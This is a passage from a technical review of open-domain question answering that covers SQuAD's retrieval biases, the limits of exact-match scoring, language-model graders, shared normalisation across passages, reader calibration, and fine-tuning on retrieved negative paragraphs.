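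The dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues published a year later uses longer vectors, of 768 numbers, and trains on questions paired with passages. It found more answers than BM25 on the other four sets, but BM25 stayed ahead on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever's top 20 passages contained a reference answer for 78.4% of the questions, against 59.1% for BM25.

| Retriever, tested on SQuAD | Recall, top 20 passages | EM |
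|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8 | 38.1 |
| Dense, trained on SQuAD | 63.2 | 29.8 |
| Dense, trained on the other four sets | 51.6 | 24.1 |
| BM25 combined with dense, trained on SQuAD | 71.5 | 36.7 |

Karpukhin's group suggested two reasons, the overlap in wording and the small number of articles behind SQuAD, but didn't test them separately. Training on SQuAD raised the dense retriever's recall by 11.6 points, even though the test questions are about articles outside the training set. So the retriever learned something from SQuAD that carries over to new articles, but not enough to match BM25.

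Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) repeated the search experiments in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, using their own code and the released models. On SQuAD, top-20 recall was 71.1 for BM25, 52.0 for the dense retriever and 75.1 for the two combined. In the combination that scaled both scores to a similar range, the best weight for BM25 was 2.0 on SQuAD and between 0.95 and 1.30 on the other datasets.

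The replication confirms that the dense retriever does badly on SQuAD, but it tested only the version not trained on SQuAD and didn't measure final answers on that dataset. Ma and colleagues considered the poor result unsurprising because SQuAD draws on so few articles. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the retriever they tested never trained on those articles and so couldn't have learned to favour them. Word overlap and unfamiliar types of question seem more likely causes.

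BERTserini and DrQA both search by matching words, so the overlap in wording between SQuAD's questions and passages helps them. Their scores on Open-SQuAD are therefore probably higher than they would be on equally clear questions from people who had not seen the text. In this respect, SQuAD makes the shortfall look smaller than it is.

### A hundred thousand questions from 536 articles

SQuAD's 87,599 training questions cover only 442 articles, or about 200 questions per article. Machine learning normally assumes that training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test examples. Questions about the same article aren't independent, because a retriever that has learned to return the article for one of them will tend to do well on the others. It can improve its training score by favouring those 442 articles out of more than five million, which doesn't help with questions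 about other articles.

The results of Lee and colleagues show this effect because of how they divided the questions. They set aside a random tenth of SQuAD's training questions for development, so nearly all the development questions were about articles that ORQA had also trained on, often the same paragraphs. They then tested ORQA on SQuAD's original development set, which comes from 48 other articles. Its score fell from 26.5 on the development questions to 20.2 on the test questions.

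Over the same change, the score of BM25 with BERT rose from 28.1 to 33.2. BM25 does not learn from the questions, so it could not have learned to prefer familiar articles. The rise probably comes from the scoring, since SQuAD's original development questions have several reference answers each and its training questions have only one. ORQA must have benefited from the extra answers too. If its score had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached about 31, which suggests that the unfamiliar articles lowered its score by about 11 points, although the measured drop was only 6.

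BM25 led ORQA by 13 points on the test questions but by only 1.6 on the development questions, although the workers had written both sets in the same way. The effect of word overlap is probably somewhere between the two. The development lead understates it because familiar articles gave ORQA an unfair advantage, and the test lead overstates it because ORQA had learned to prefer the wrong articles.

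Lee's group advised people interested in end-to-end systems to "no longer train and evaluate with SQuAD". This is good advice for anyone whose retriever learns from the questions, but it applies less to DrQA and BERTserini, whose search formulas don't. Even for those two, the 10,570 test questions are less varied than their number suggests, because they cover only 48 articles. A system that happens to search well for a few of those subjects could gain a point or two.

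SQuAD is still useful for other purposes. As a reading test, it supplies the paragraph, so the incomplete questions make sense and no search is needed. It also works as a stress test if the reader gets the whole article. About 90% of the questions are then clear, and the other paragraphs make good distractors because they discuss the same subject in similar words. When Clark and Gardner tried this, a reader with ordinary training began to lose accuracy once it had more than two paragraphs to choose from. The same kind of reader kept improving with more text on one version of TriviaQA, so SQuAD revealed a weakness that the other test did not reveal.

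### Correct answers that score zero

EM compares strings, so it rejects any correct answer that isn't in the reference list. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from SQuAD. For the question about the army that liberated Warsaw, "Napoleon" scores zero because the reference is "Napoleon's". For a question about sea levels, "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero because the reference is "50–140 cm".

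F1 doesn't help in either case, since the answers share no complete token with the references. It can also give a wrong answer a high score. For a question about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computing problems, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", but the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 84.

Extra reference answers reduce the problem and can raise a score by several points. In *Multi-passage BERT*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT system trained to compare answers between passages. It scored 42.8 EM on their validation questions and 51.2 on their test questions. They attributed the difference to the number of reference answers, since each validation question has one and each test question has at least three.

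The two sets also differ in their articles. Wang and colleagues took the 5,000 validation questions at random from SQuAD's training set, so their system had trained on other questions about the same articles. The test questions are about new articles. Familiar articles should make the validation questions easier, in which case the extra references add even more than 8.4 points. But the new articles may happen to have easier questions, and we can't tell from these two scores.

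Bulian and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they scored the same answers twice, first against one reference answer and then against all the available ones, three on average. The answers came from three readers that were given the paragraph for each of SQuAD's development questions. F1 rose from 73.3 to 80.8 for the weakest reader and from 87.3 to 95.0 for the strongest, increases of 9% to 10%. The F1 of Wang's system rose by about 10% between the two sets, from 53.4 to 59.0, so the number of references alone could plausibly account for the whole difference.

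Adding other names for the same thing helps less. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and accepted all the aliases listed there, such as "Tim Cook" for "Timothy Donald Cook". With these aliases, their system's EM rose from 49.3 to 51.8 on TriviaQA and from 34.9 to 36.4 on Natural Questions, but only from 18.9 to 19.6 on SQuAD. Freebase had aliases for 72% of the answers in Natural Questions and 32% of SQuAD's, many of which are ordinary phrases and not names. (The SQuAD scores are so low partly because Si and colleagues used one reference per question and a dense retriever, so they aren't comparable with BERTserini's.)

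Human checkers accepted 47 of 50 SQuAD answers that the aliases had changed from wrong to right. Using the aliases to label training passages worked less well, and 16 of 50 new SQuAD examples were wrong. For example, one question asks for Everton football club's nickname, "the people's club", but the database listed "Everton F. C." as an alias for it.

### What people say about the rejected answers

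Strict scoring widens the gap between 80.8 and 38.6 only if it rejects more good answers in open-corpus answering than when the paragraph is given. Both scores use the same development questions and lists of reference answers, so much of the effect should cancel out. Human judgements of both kinds of answer allow a rough estimate of this effect.

With the paragraph given, Bulian's raters accepted 83.3% of the answers from a reader with an EM of 71.6, a gain of about 12 points. The gains were 8 and 7 points for two stronger readers, with EM scores of 88.6 and 89.8. BERT-Base's EM is between the first reader's and those of the two stronger ones, so its gain would probably be around 10 points.

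The most useful figures for open-corpus answering come from Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and could use a search engine to check. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person decided those.

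The score of the system with Karpukhin's dense retriever and an extractive reader rose 12.9 points, from 45.9 to 58.8. If BERTserini's score rose as much and BERT-Base's rose 10 points, the gap would shrink from 42 points to about 39. This estimate is crude because the 12.9-point gain comes from a different question set, Natural Questions. That set also has fewer reference answers per question than SQuAD's development set, so the gain on Open-SQuAD might well be smaller. None of these studies had people re-score answers on Open-SQuAD.

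Kamalloo and colleagues also looked at why EM rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Half meant the same as a reference answer but were worded differently. Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions and incorrect references.

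Generative readers gain much more from human scoring because they often answer in full sentences, which EM marks wrong. OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering from memory with no examples in its prompt, scored 12.6 by EM and 71.4 by human judgement. With 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt, its EM score rose to 33.9, largely because the samples showed what form the answers should take. Its score by human judgement rose to 75.8, the highest of the 12 systems.

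Two other projects found scoring errors large enough to change rankings. In a 2020 contest for open-corpus systems, human raters judged 13% of the answers that matched no reference to be definitely correct and another 17% possibly correct, according to *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021). Human scoring could reverse the order of two systems whose EM scores were within about one point of each other. For *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), people judged the answers of five systems, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. On Natural Questions, the human scores were 5 to 20 points higher than the string-matching scores, and the system that came last by string matching came third by human judgement. On TriviaQA, the differences were at most 5 points.

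### Can a language model do the grading?

Human grading is slow, so many researchers now give a language model the question, the references and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked this method on 1,288 answers from eight open-weight models. The best grader, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with human judgements (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for EM. It did well on numbers and dates and less well on job titles.

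Ho and colleagues used four reading tests that supply the passage with the question, and SQuAD was not among them. Grading is easier on such tests than in open-corpus answering, where a system may find a true answer that the question's author never saw. A grader that relies on the reference answers can easily reject it.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured this problem on 141 hand-labelled answers from two recent models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba. EM rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer cut the number of correct answers rejected to 19 but let in two wrong ones.

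They then compared graders on a larger set of answers from the five systems in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, with new human labels for 400 of the answers. The labellers looked up the facts themselves and did not see the reference answers. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong in the original dataset are factually correct, so the human scores in that dataset are probably too low as well.

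Three graders used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model and had only the reference answers to judge by. They withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 8% with a grader that accepts answers that match the references and checks the rest against evidence from Wikipedia. This grader gave wrong answers 7% of full credit on average. Two of the other graders gave about the same, and the strictest gave 3%.

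Their grader searches for evidence using the question alone, so the answer can't influence what it finds. This should work for the two thirds of SQuAD's questions that make sense by themselves. For "What was the first step in the reforms?", the grader would have the same difficulty as the system it grades, because nothing in the question indicates which reforms the worker was reading about.

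## Why can a reader's scores not be compared across passages?

BERTserini often marked the right answer in one paragraph and then returned a wrong one from another. Its reader had learned from SQuAD to compare spans only within a paragraph, so a score of 7 in one paragraph need not mean the same as a score of 7 in the next. The remedy is to train the reader to compare spans from different passages too. In the most controlled test, Wang and colleagues raised a BERT system's score on Open-SQuAD from 45.4 to 51.2 EM by making only this change.

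### Scores without a fixed level

During ordinary training, a softmax turns the start scores in one paragraph into probabilities. Suppose the reader adds the same number *c* to every start score in the paragraph. This multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and their sum as well, so the factor cancels:

exp(sᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + c) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A paragraph whose candidates score 4, 1 and 0 gets the same probabilities, and the same training loss, as one whose candidates score 104, 101 and 100. Training on single paragraphs constrains the gaps between scores but not their overall level, which depends on how the network represents each text. DrQA chooses among paragraphs by comparing these raw scores, and BERTserini does the same after combining them with the search score.

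Comparing probabilities instead of raw scores removes the effect of each paragraph's overall score level, but the probabilities of the possible answers in a paragraph add up to 1 even when none of them is correct. If the question asks for a number and the paragraph has only one, that number can get nearly all the probability, even if it is the population of an unrelated town.

The following example uses invented scores for three passages with three candidate answers each. Each candidate has a single score instead of separate start and end scores.

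| Passage | Scores | Top candidate's probability within its passage | Top candidate's probability across all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (has the answer, which scores 4) | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| B (no answer) | 7, 6, 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| C (no answer) | 2, −3, −3 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |

Choosing by raw score selects passage B, whose 7 is the highest in the table. Choosing by the probabilities within each passage selects C, whose top candidate has a low score but no close rival, and both choices are wrong. If A and B were the only passages, choosing by probability would correctly select A, but only by luck.

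Ordinary training does almost nothing to correct this, because the loss is already low. When the reader trains on A alone, the loss is −ln 0.936, or about 0.07. If one softmax covers all nine candidates, the correct one has a probability of only 0.028 and the loss is about 3.6.

The corrections also depend on which passages the softmax includes. A training step raises the correct score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that candidate's probability. With A alone in the softmax, the increase has a relative size of 0.06, and B and C have no effect. With all three passages, the increase is 0.97, and the scores of B's candidates fall by 0.56, 0.20 and 0.20 on the same scale.

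### Shared normalisation

Clark and Gardner proposed this single softmax in 2017 and called it shared normalisation. The probability that the answer starts at token *i* of passage *p* becomes:

P(start = i in p) = exp(sᵢₚ) / Σ_q Σⱼ exp(sⱼ_q)

The sum now runs over every token *j* of every passage *q* sampled for the question. The reader still processes each passage separately, so it needs no new parameters. Adding 100 to the scores in A alone now changes the probabilities, so training has to set the level of each passage's scores relative to the others. A constant added to the scores in all the passages still cancels, but it doesn't affect which span scores highest.

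For SQuAD, they ranked the paragraphs of each article by how well their words matched the question, and in each round of training sampled two of the top four. At least one of the two had to contain the answer. At test time, they gave the reader a growing number of paragraphs from the article. It read them one by one and returned the span with the highest score.

The ordinary reader lost accuracy when given more than two paragraphs. The reader with shared normalisation peaked at 64.08 EM with 15 paragraphs and stayed accurate with many more, although it had compared only two at a time in training. On single paragraphs, shared normalisation lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

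Ho, Zhou and He repeated the experiment with the released code in *When to Fold'em* (2021). On single paragraphs, they report 71.51 EM with ordinary training and 71.44 with shared normalisation. The reader with ordinary training again did very badly as the number of paragraphs grew.

Clark and Gardner give examples of the ordinary reader's errors. For "How many tree species are in the rainforest?", it found the right answer, "1,100", in one paragraph but gave a higher score to "1,160,000", the area of a region in square miles, in another. For "Who was Warsz?", the answer was a medieval nobleman, but the reader gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a sentence about famous people born in Warsaw.

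Both wrong answers are of the right type, a number and a person. This fits Clark and Gardner's second explanation, which they give in addition to the unconstrained level of the scores. A reader trained only on paragraphs with answers can succeed by looking for a phrase of the right type, so training does not require it to learn that such a phrase may be irrelevant.

The comparison with ordinary training doesn't separate the two explanations, because the reader with shared normalisation also trained on paragraphs without an answer. The three other methods that Clark and Gardner tried are a better comparison, because they all used such paragraphs too.

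| Training method | How it works | EM, right paragraph given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One softmax per paragraph, always with an answer | 71.60 |
| Shared normalisation | One softmax over separately processed paragraphs | 71.16 |
| Merge | Joins the paragraphs into one text, with a separator token between them | 71.20 |
| No-answer option | Adds a score for "no answer here" to each paragraph's softmax | 71.51 |
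| Sigmoid | Turns each token's score into its own probability, without a softmax | 70.28 |

On whole SQuAD articles, all four alternatives to ordinary training helped, but only shared normalisation kept its accuracy with large numbers of paragraphs. So training on paragraphs that contain no answer is useful, and the shared softmax provides a further benefit.

Clark and Gardner suggest that merging and the no-answer option lagged behind because neither fixes the overall level of the scores. With a no-answer option, adding the same constant to every span score and to the no-answer score still leaves the probabilities unchanged. With merging, the network processes paragraphs together in training but one at a time in the test, so it may never learn to score separate paragraphs at a consistent level. The sigmoid method does fix the level, because each score must give a sensible probability on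 its own. But it lowered accuracy on single paragraphs, especially on TriviaQA, and Clark and Gardner suspect that it works poorly when answers are wrongly labelled.

A system can also remove the constant by subtracting the no-answer score from the best span's score. If the best span scores 7 and no-answer scores 9, the difference is −2, and it stays −2 if the reader adds 100 to both. These differences can be compared across passages, but they can still be wrong. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use the difference in one part of RINSE, a program that judges whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question. In tests on pairs of examples where only one side had sufficient text, this part alone gave that side the higher score in 69.5% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of invented news stories, the figure was only 50.8%, because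 the stories still contained plausible answers after the needed fact was removed.

### The same change with BERT

Wang's group tested shared normalisation with BERT in 2019, in a model called Multi-passage BERT. Their comparison is better controlled than Clark and Gardner's because they also trained the baseline on retrieved passages without answers, for which the correct output was the marker token at the start of the input. Both systems used BERT-Base, the same passages and the same passage ranker, and differed only in whether the softmax covered one passage or all the passages for a question.

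On Open-SQuAD, the baseline scored 45.4 EM, Multi-passage BERT scored 51.2, and a version built on BERT-Large scored 53.0. The shared softmax raised F1 by 6.5 points on Open-SQuAD, but by only 2.2, 1.9 and 0.6 points on three collections of trivia questions. It isn't clear why the gain was so much larger on Open-SQuAD.

The baseline and Multi-passage BERT are identical when they read a single passage, because the two kinds of softmax are then the same. When Wang and colleagues gave them more passages, the baseline's F1 fell sharply if it used only its span scores. Multi-passage BERT improved up to about ten passages and then levelled off, but it kept improving when it also used the ranker's scores.

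The baseline scores 45.4, which is 6.8 points above BERTserini's 38.6. Unlike BERTserini, it was trained on retrieved passages and has a ranker, and it also divides the articles differently. Wang's group measured the effects of the ranker and of how the articles are divided.

### Windows and rankers

They first divided Wikipedia into separate passages of a fixed length and tested the system on their validation questions. The length made little difference. The system scored 34.8 EM with single sentences, and 35.5, 35.7 and 34.8 with passages of 50, 100 and 200 words.

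Overlap mattered much more, raising the score from 35.7 to 40.4 when each 100-word window started 50 words after the previous one. A fixed cut can separate an answer from the words that identify it. With half-overlapping windows, almost every word falls into two windows, and in one of them it has at least 25 words on either side. Overlap may also help because the system adds up the scores of identical answer strings from different passages, so a single mention can count twice if both of its windows are retrieved.

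The ranker is a second BERT model that reads the question with each of the 100 passages BM25 returns and gives each passage one score. A softmax over all the passages turns the scores into probabilities, so the ranker also learns by comparing passages. Multi-passage BERT then reads the top 30 passages. Reordering the passages raised the system's score from 40.4 to 41.3, and multiplying each span's probability by its passage's probability raised it to 42.8.

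This gain of 2.4 points is much smaller than Mindstone's lead of 15.3 points over BERTserini, though that lead may not all come from Mindstone's ranker. A ranker probably also helps more when the reader's scores are not comparable across passages, because it then does the job of shared normalisation. In Wang's experiment, the ranker's scores partly made up for the baseline's decline with more passages, which fits this account.

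Karpukhin and colleagues' reader gives each passage a selection score, and the system returns the best span from the passage with the highest score, so it never has to compare spans from different passages. They train this score by contrasting one passage that contains the answer with several that don't, all from the retriever's top 100. The drawback is that the system can't recover from choosing the wrong passage, even if the reader found a good span in another one.

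### Labels and the shared softmax

SQuAD's workers marked where each answer occurs, but most other question sets give only the answer string. Training on those sets uses distant supervision, which treats a passage containing the string as a positive example. Some occurrences of the string have nothing to do with the question, and a shared softmax can make the problem worse.

In *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter*, Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of softmax on TriviaQA, using BERT-Base and up to eight paragraphs from each document. When training treated every occurrence of the answer string as correct, a separate softmax for each paragraph gave an F1 of 70.4, and a shared one gave 65.2. Only the separate version had a no-answer option, so Cheng's group suggest that the shared version failed to learn which paragraphs were irrelevant.

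The shared softmax did best when training required only that some occurrence of the answer in the document be correct, which let the reader ignore coincidental matches. F1 rose to 75.3, compared with at most 73.0 for separate softmaxes. Combining the two training losses gave 75.9. Fine-tuning first on SQuAD 2.0, which has marked spans and unanswerable questions, reduced the shared version's lead from 2.3 points to 0.6. Clean examples can therefore provide part of the benefit of shared normalisation, at least when the reader gets a document that is known to contain the answer.

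### Reading the passages together

Shared normalisation makes scores comparable, but the reader still works on each passage without knowing what the others contain. Fusion-in-Decoder, the generative reader of Izacard and Grave, removes this limit at the last stage, where its decoder D draws on the encoder's output E(pₖ) for every passage as it writes the answer *a*:

a = D([E(p₁); E(p₂); …; E(pₙ)])

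At each step, the decoder computes one softmax over its vocabulary, regardless of the number of passages, so the system has no separate answers to compare. The decoder learns which passages to use from the training loss on the final answer.

Encoding the passages separately saves much computation. With 100 passages of 250 tokens, each layer of the encoder compares 100 × 250², or 6.25 million, pairs of tokens. If the passages formed one text of 25,000 tokens, it would compare 625 million.

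On Open-SQuAD, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 53.4 EM in its base size and 56.7 in its large size, 2.2 and 3.7 points above the matching versions of Multi-passage BERT. Both systems searched the 2016 Wikipedia with BM25. However, Fusion-in-Decoder read 100 passages, compared with 30 for Multi-passage BERT, and its base model has twice as many parameters as BERT-Base, so the gain may have little to do with generating answers instead of extracting them from the passages.

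Izacard and Grave's model scored 3.5 points higher on Natural Questions and 6 points higher on TriviaQA when given 100 passages instead of 10. Most extractive readers, they noted, seemed to peak at 10 to 20 passages. They took this difference as evidence that generative models are good at combining passages.

To use many passages well, however, a generative reader also has to be trained on the amount of text it will get. A model trained with only five passages per question scored 37.8 on Natural Questions when tested with 100, while one trained with 100 scored 46.5. Training the five-passage model for another 1,000 steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0.

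Extractive readers can also benefit from 100 passages if they share information between the passages. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) added ten tokens to the encoder that attend to every token in every passage, and the tokens in each passage can attend to these ten. It also scored whole spans, with one softmax over all the spans in all the passages.

| Reader, tested on Natural Questions | EM |
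|---|---|
| Extractive baseline | 45.7 |
| With one softmax over all spans | 48.0 |
| With information shared between passages | 48.9 |
| With both | 54.9 |

Together, the two changes added 9.2 points, more than the 5.5-point sum of their separate effects. This reader kept improving as the number of passages increased to 100. It beat a later version of Fusion-in-Decoder, which scored 49.6 with twice as many parameters, but came 0.6 points behind it on TriviaQA. On this evidence, reading the passages together matters more than generating the answer.

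Most current chatbots go further and take the question and all the passages as a single text. This lets the model relate any passage to any other from the first layer on, but the order of the passages can affect the answer. Earlier work reviewed in *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) found that models that read one long text use information near the beginning and end better than information in the middle. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes that Fusion-in-Decoder is insensitive to order, because its encoder does not record a passage's place in the list.

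### How far to trust a generative reader's confidence

A generative reader can produce an answer without scoring each passage separately. But the system still has to decide whether to show that answer, search again or decline to answer, and this requires a confidence score that is comparable across questions.

The obvious measure is the answer's probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) explains that this product favours short answers. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9 and a six-token answer gets 0.53. Many methods correct for this by taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer, which brings the six-token answer back to 0.9.

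Correcting for length isn't enough when the model has retrieved text to read. Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions that a good measure of uncertainty should meet. For example, if the retrieved text is irrelevant and the answer doesn't change, the uncertainty should stay about the same. If the text turns a right answer into a wrong one, the uncertainty should rise. Existing measures met only two of the conditions and usually violated the other three.

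In *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022) measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. A system that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 40 points. On Natural Questions, the error was 37.1 points for Karpukhin's extractive reader and 55.1 for Fusion-in-Decoder. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Fusion-in-Decoder has no ready list of competing answers and they built one from likely spans in the passages.

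They then tried temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before the softmax to make the probabilities less extreme. Adjusting only the reader reduced the errors to 8.6 and 47.3 points, while adjusting the reader and the retriever together reduced them to 2.9 and 3.8.

Dhuliawala's group attribute the overconfidence to training only on positive documents, citing Clark and Gardner. This explanation partly fits Karpukhin's reader, which learns to mark spans only in passages that contain the answer. It doesn't fit Fusion-in-Decoder, which had the larger error and trains on up to 100 retrieved passages per question, whether or not they contain the answer. The benefit of including the retriever is more convincing, because a reader's probability for an answer doesn't account for the chance that the search failed. *Know Before You Fetch* reports that in two of its test settings,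 the retriever's scores indicated which questions would benefit from more passages, but the reader's confidence did not.

Chatbots can also state their confidence in words. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for an answer and a percentage showing how confident they were in it. With three retrieved passages, the average calibration error was above 40 points for every model. In a controlled test, they gave two of the models one passage that supported the right answer and two additional passages. The models became more confident when the additional passages were irrelevant. Passages that contradicted the right answer barely changed their confidence, but the calibration error rose by roughly a third. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Much larger models, which the experiment did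 not include, may do better.

Telling a model to decline does not solve the problem either. Chen, Hua and Xiao instructed 12 open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose documents were insufficient. Some also declined questions that they could have answered from the text, up to 29.7% of them.

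RINSE, their separate check, looks at the question and the passages before the model writes anything. It gave sufficient text the higher score in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna when asked directly whether the text was enough. When RINSE was used as a filter in front of the 12 models, it cut the average share of questions they answered despite insufficient text from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also cut the share of answerable questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

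## Does training on passages without an answer improve the reader?

Training on passages without an answer improves BERT readers on Open-SQuAD. In an experiment that changed only the fine-tuning data, a reader trained on SQuAD scored 41.8 EM. A reader trained on retrieved paragraphs that contain the answer scored 44.0, and adding retrieved paragraphs without the answer raised this to 48.7. Training on SQuAD first and then on the retrieved paragraphs scored highest, at 50.2. Results for recent, larger generative readers are less consistent, and some versions of this training make them worse.

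### Making training data with the search engine

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019), mostly the same group that built BERTserini, report the experiment in *Data Augmentation for BERT Fine-Tuning in Open-Domain Question Answering*. They were concerned that SQuAD's training paragraphs come from only 442 articles and always contain an answer, unlike the paragraphs BERTserini reads.

For each of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, they retrieved the top ten Wikipedia paragraphs with BM25. They labeled paragraphs that contained the reference answer string as positive examples and the rest as negative. This is distant supervision, since nobody checked the labels by hand. It produced 118,406 positive examples and 591,932 negative ones, about five negatives for every positive.

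The usual way to train BERT on a paragraph without an answer is to treat the marker token at the start of the input as the correct answer. Suppose the marker scores 3 and three candidate answers in the paragraph score 7, 6 and 6 (invented numbers, with one score per candidate). The softmax gives the marker a probability of about 0.01, so the loss is about 4.6. The next training step raises the marker's score and lowers the candidates' scores, with the largest reduction for the one that scored 7. SQuAD's own examples never penalise all the candidates in a paragraph, because one of them is always correct. The loss still compares scores only within one paragraph, so it doesn't put the scores of different paragraphs on a common scale as directly as shared normalisation does.

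Yang's group kept the rest of the system the same. Every version used BERT-Base and read the same 100 paragraphs for each test question. These paragraphs contained a reference answer for 85.9% of the questions. The reader trained only on SQuAD scored 3.2 points higher than the published BERTserini because the group had improved the software, mainly by upgrading the search library. The group repeated the experiment on TriviaQA and on two Chinese reading tests, CMRC and DRCD, searching Wikipedia in the matching language.

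| Fine-tuning data (EM) | SQuAD | TriviaQA | CMRC | DRCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset only | 41.8 | 51.0 | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Retrieved positives | 44.0 | 48.2 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Retrieved positives and negatives | 48.7 | 54.4 | 48.3 | 53.2 |
| Original and retrieved data, shuffled together | 45.7 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| Retrieved data, then original | 47.4 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 53.4 |
| Original data, then retrieved | 50.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 54.4 |

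Training only on paragraphs with an answer had mixed effects and lowered the score on two of the four datasets. Adding paragraphs without an answer raised it on all four, by 2.7 to 6.2 points. This also multiplied the number of training examples, but a reader can't learn where answers begin and end from paragraphs that have none, so the gain must come from learning what to reject.

### Better choices among the same answers

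*Distant Supervision for Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning in Retrieval-Based Question Answering* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a fuller version of the study, gives some evidence about what changed in the reader. It uses the same lenient score as the BERTserini paper, which accepts a correct answer from any retrieved paragraph. On Open-SQuAD, the new training hardly changed this score but considerably raised the share of questions with a correct final answer.

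Xie and colleagues concluded that the reader extracted better phrases because it modeled context better. It seems more natural to think that the reader became better at choosing among paragraphs, which had been BERTserini's main weakness, because it had marked the right answer in at least one paragraph about as often before.

One of their examples is the question "Super Bowl 50 decided the NFL champion for what season?" The reader trained only on SQuAD chose a paragraph about Super Bowl XXXVII, which ends with the words "for the 2002 season". When also trained on retrieved paragraphs, it chose one about Super Bowl 50, which gives the correct year, 2015. The researchers noticed that in SQuAD, questions containing "what season" are often answered by a phrase of the form "X season". A reader trained only on SQuAD learns to mark whatever precedes "season", even in an obviously wrong paragraph.

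On SQuAD, the training improved scores for every type of question. "Where" questions had the largest relative gain, from 28.7 to 41.1 EM, while "why" questions rose only from 34.2 to 36.2. Answers to "why" questions tend to be long phrases, which are hard to match word for word. On CMRC, most types improved, but scores for "who" and "why" questions each fell by just under two points.

With a slightly different selection of training paragraphs, the 2020 system scored 51.2 on Open-SQuAD. This equals the score of the BERT-Base version of Multi-passage BERT, although the 2020 system had neither shared normalisation nor a passage ranker. Wang's baseline, which also trained on negative passages, scored only 45.4. How a group selects and orders its training data may therefore matter as much as the choice of softmax.

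### Why the order matters

On all four datasets, fine-tuning on the original data first and the retrieved data second beat the reverse order by 1.0 to 3.9 points, although both orders use the same examples. Order matters because the later stage can overwrite the earlier stage's effect on the network's parameters. If SQuAD comes last, the reader finishes on paragraphs that all contain an answer, so nothing penalises a high score for an irrelevant phrase, and some of what the reader learned from the negatives fades. If SQuAD comes first, the reader learns from its hand-marked answers where answers start and stop, then finishes on the kind of text it will get in the test.

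Yang and colleagues turned this into a rule that training should start with the dataset "furthest" from the test data and end with the "closest". The order that follows this rule always scored higher than the other order, but it gave the best score of all on only two of the datasets. On DRCD, shuffling everything together worked best. Xie and colleagues explain that DRCD's own paragraphs are so similar to the retrieved ones that there is little reason to separate them.

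On TriviaQA, training on the retrieved data without the original dataset worked best. The 2019 paper attributes this to a mismatch in the type of text, because TriviaQA's training documents include noisy web pages and the system searches Wikipedia at test time. The 2020 paper adds that TriviaQA's original labels also came from distant supervision, so they are no cleaner than the retrieved ones. TriviaQA has no equivalent of SQuAD's hand-marked spans, which are worth training on first. Both explanations are plausible, although leaving out the original data gained only 0.7 points. Finishing on TriviaQA's original data clearly hurt, lowering the score to 49.8, below the 51.0 from using that data alone.

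The effect of the last stage doesn't explain why shuffling did so badly on SQuAD. SQuAD examples made up only 11% of the shuffled set, yet including them lowered the score from 48.7 to 45.7, which is below the 47.4 from finishing on SQuAD. On the other three datasets, shuffling beat finishing on the original data. The paper gives one score for each condition, so part of this difference may be variation between training runs.

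### Wrong labels

Labelling by string match turns accidental matches into positive examples, so the reader learns to mark phrases that have nothing to do with the question. Taking more paragraphs per question gives more training data but also more accidental matches, because paragraphs further down the ranking are less likely to be relevant.

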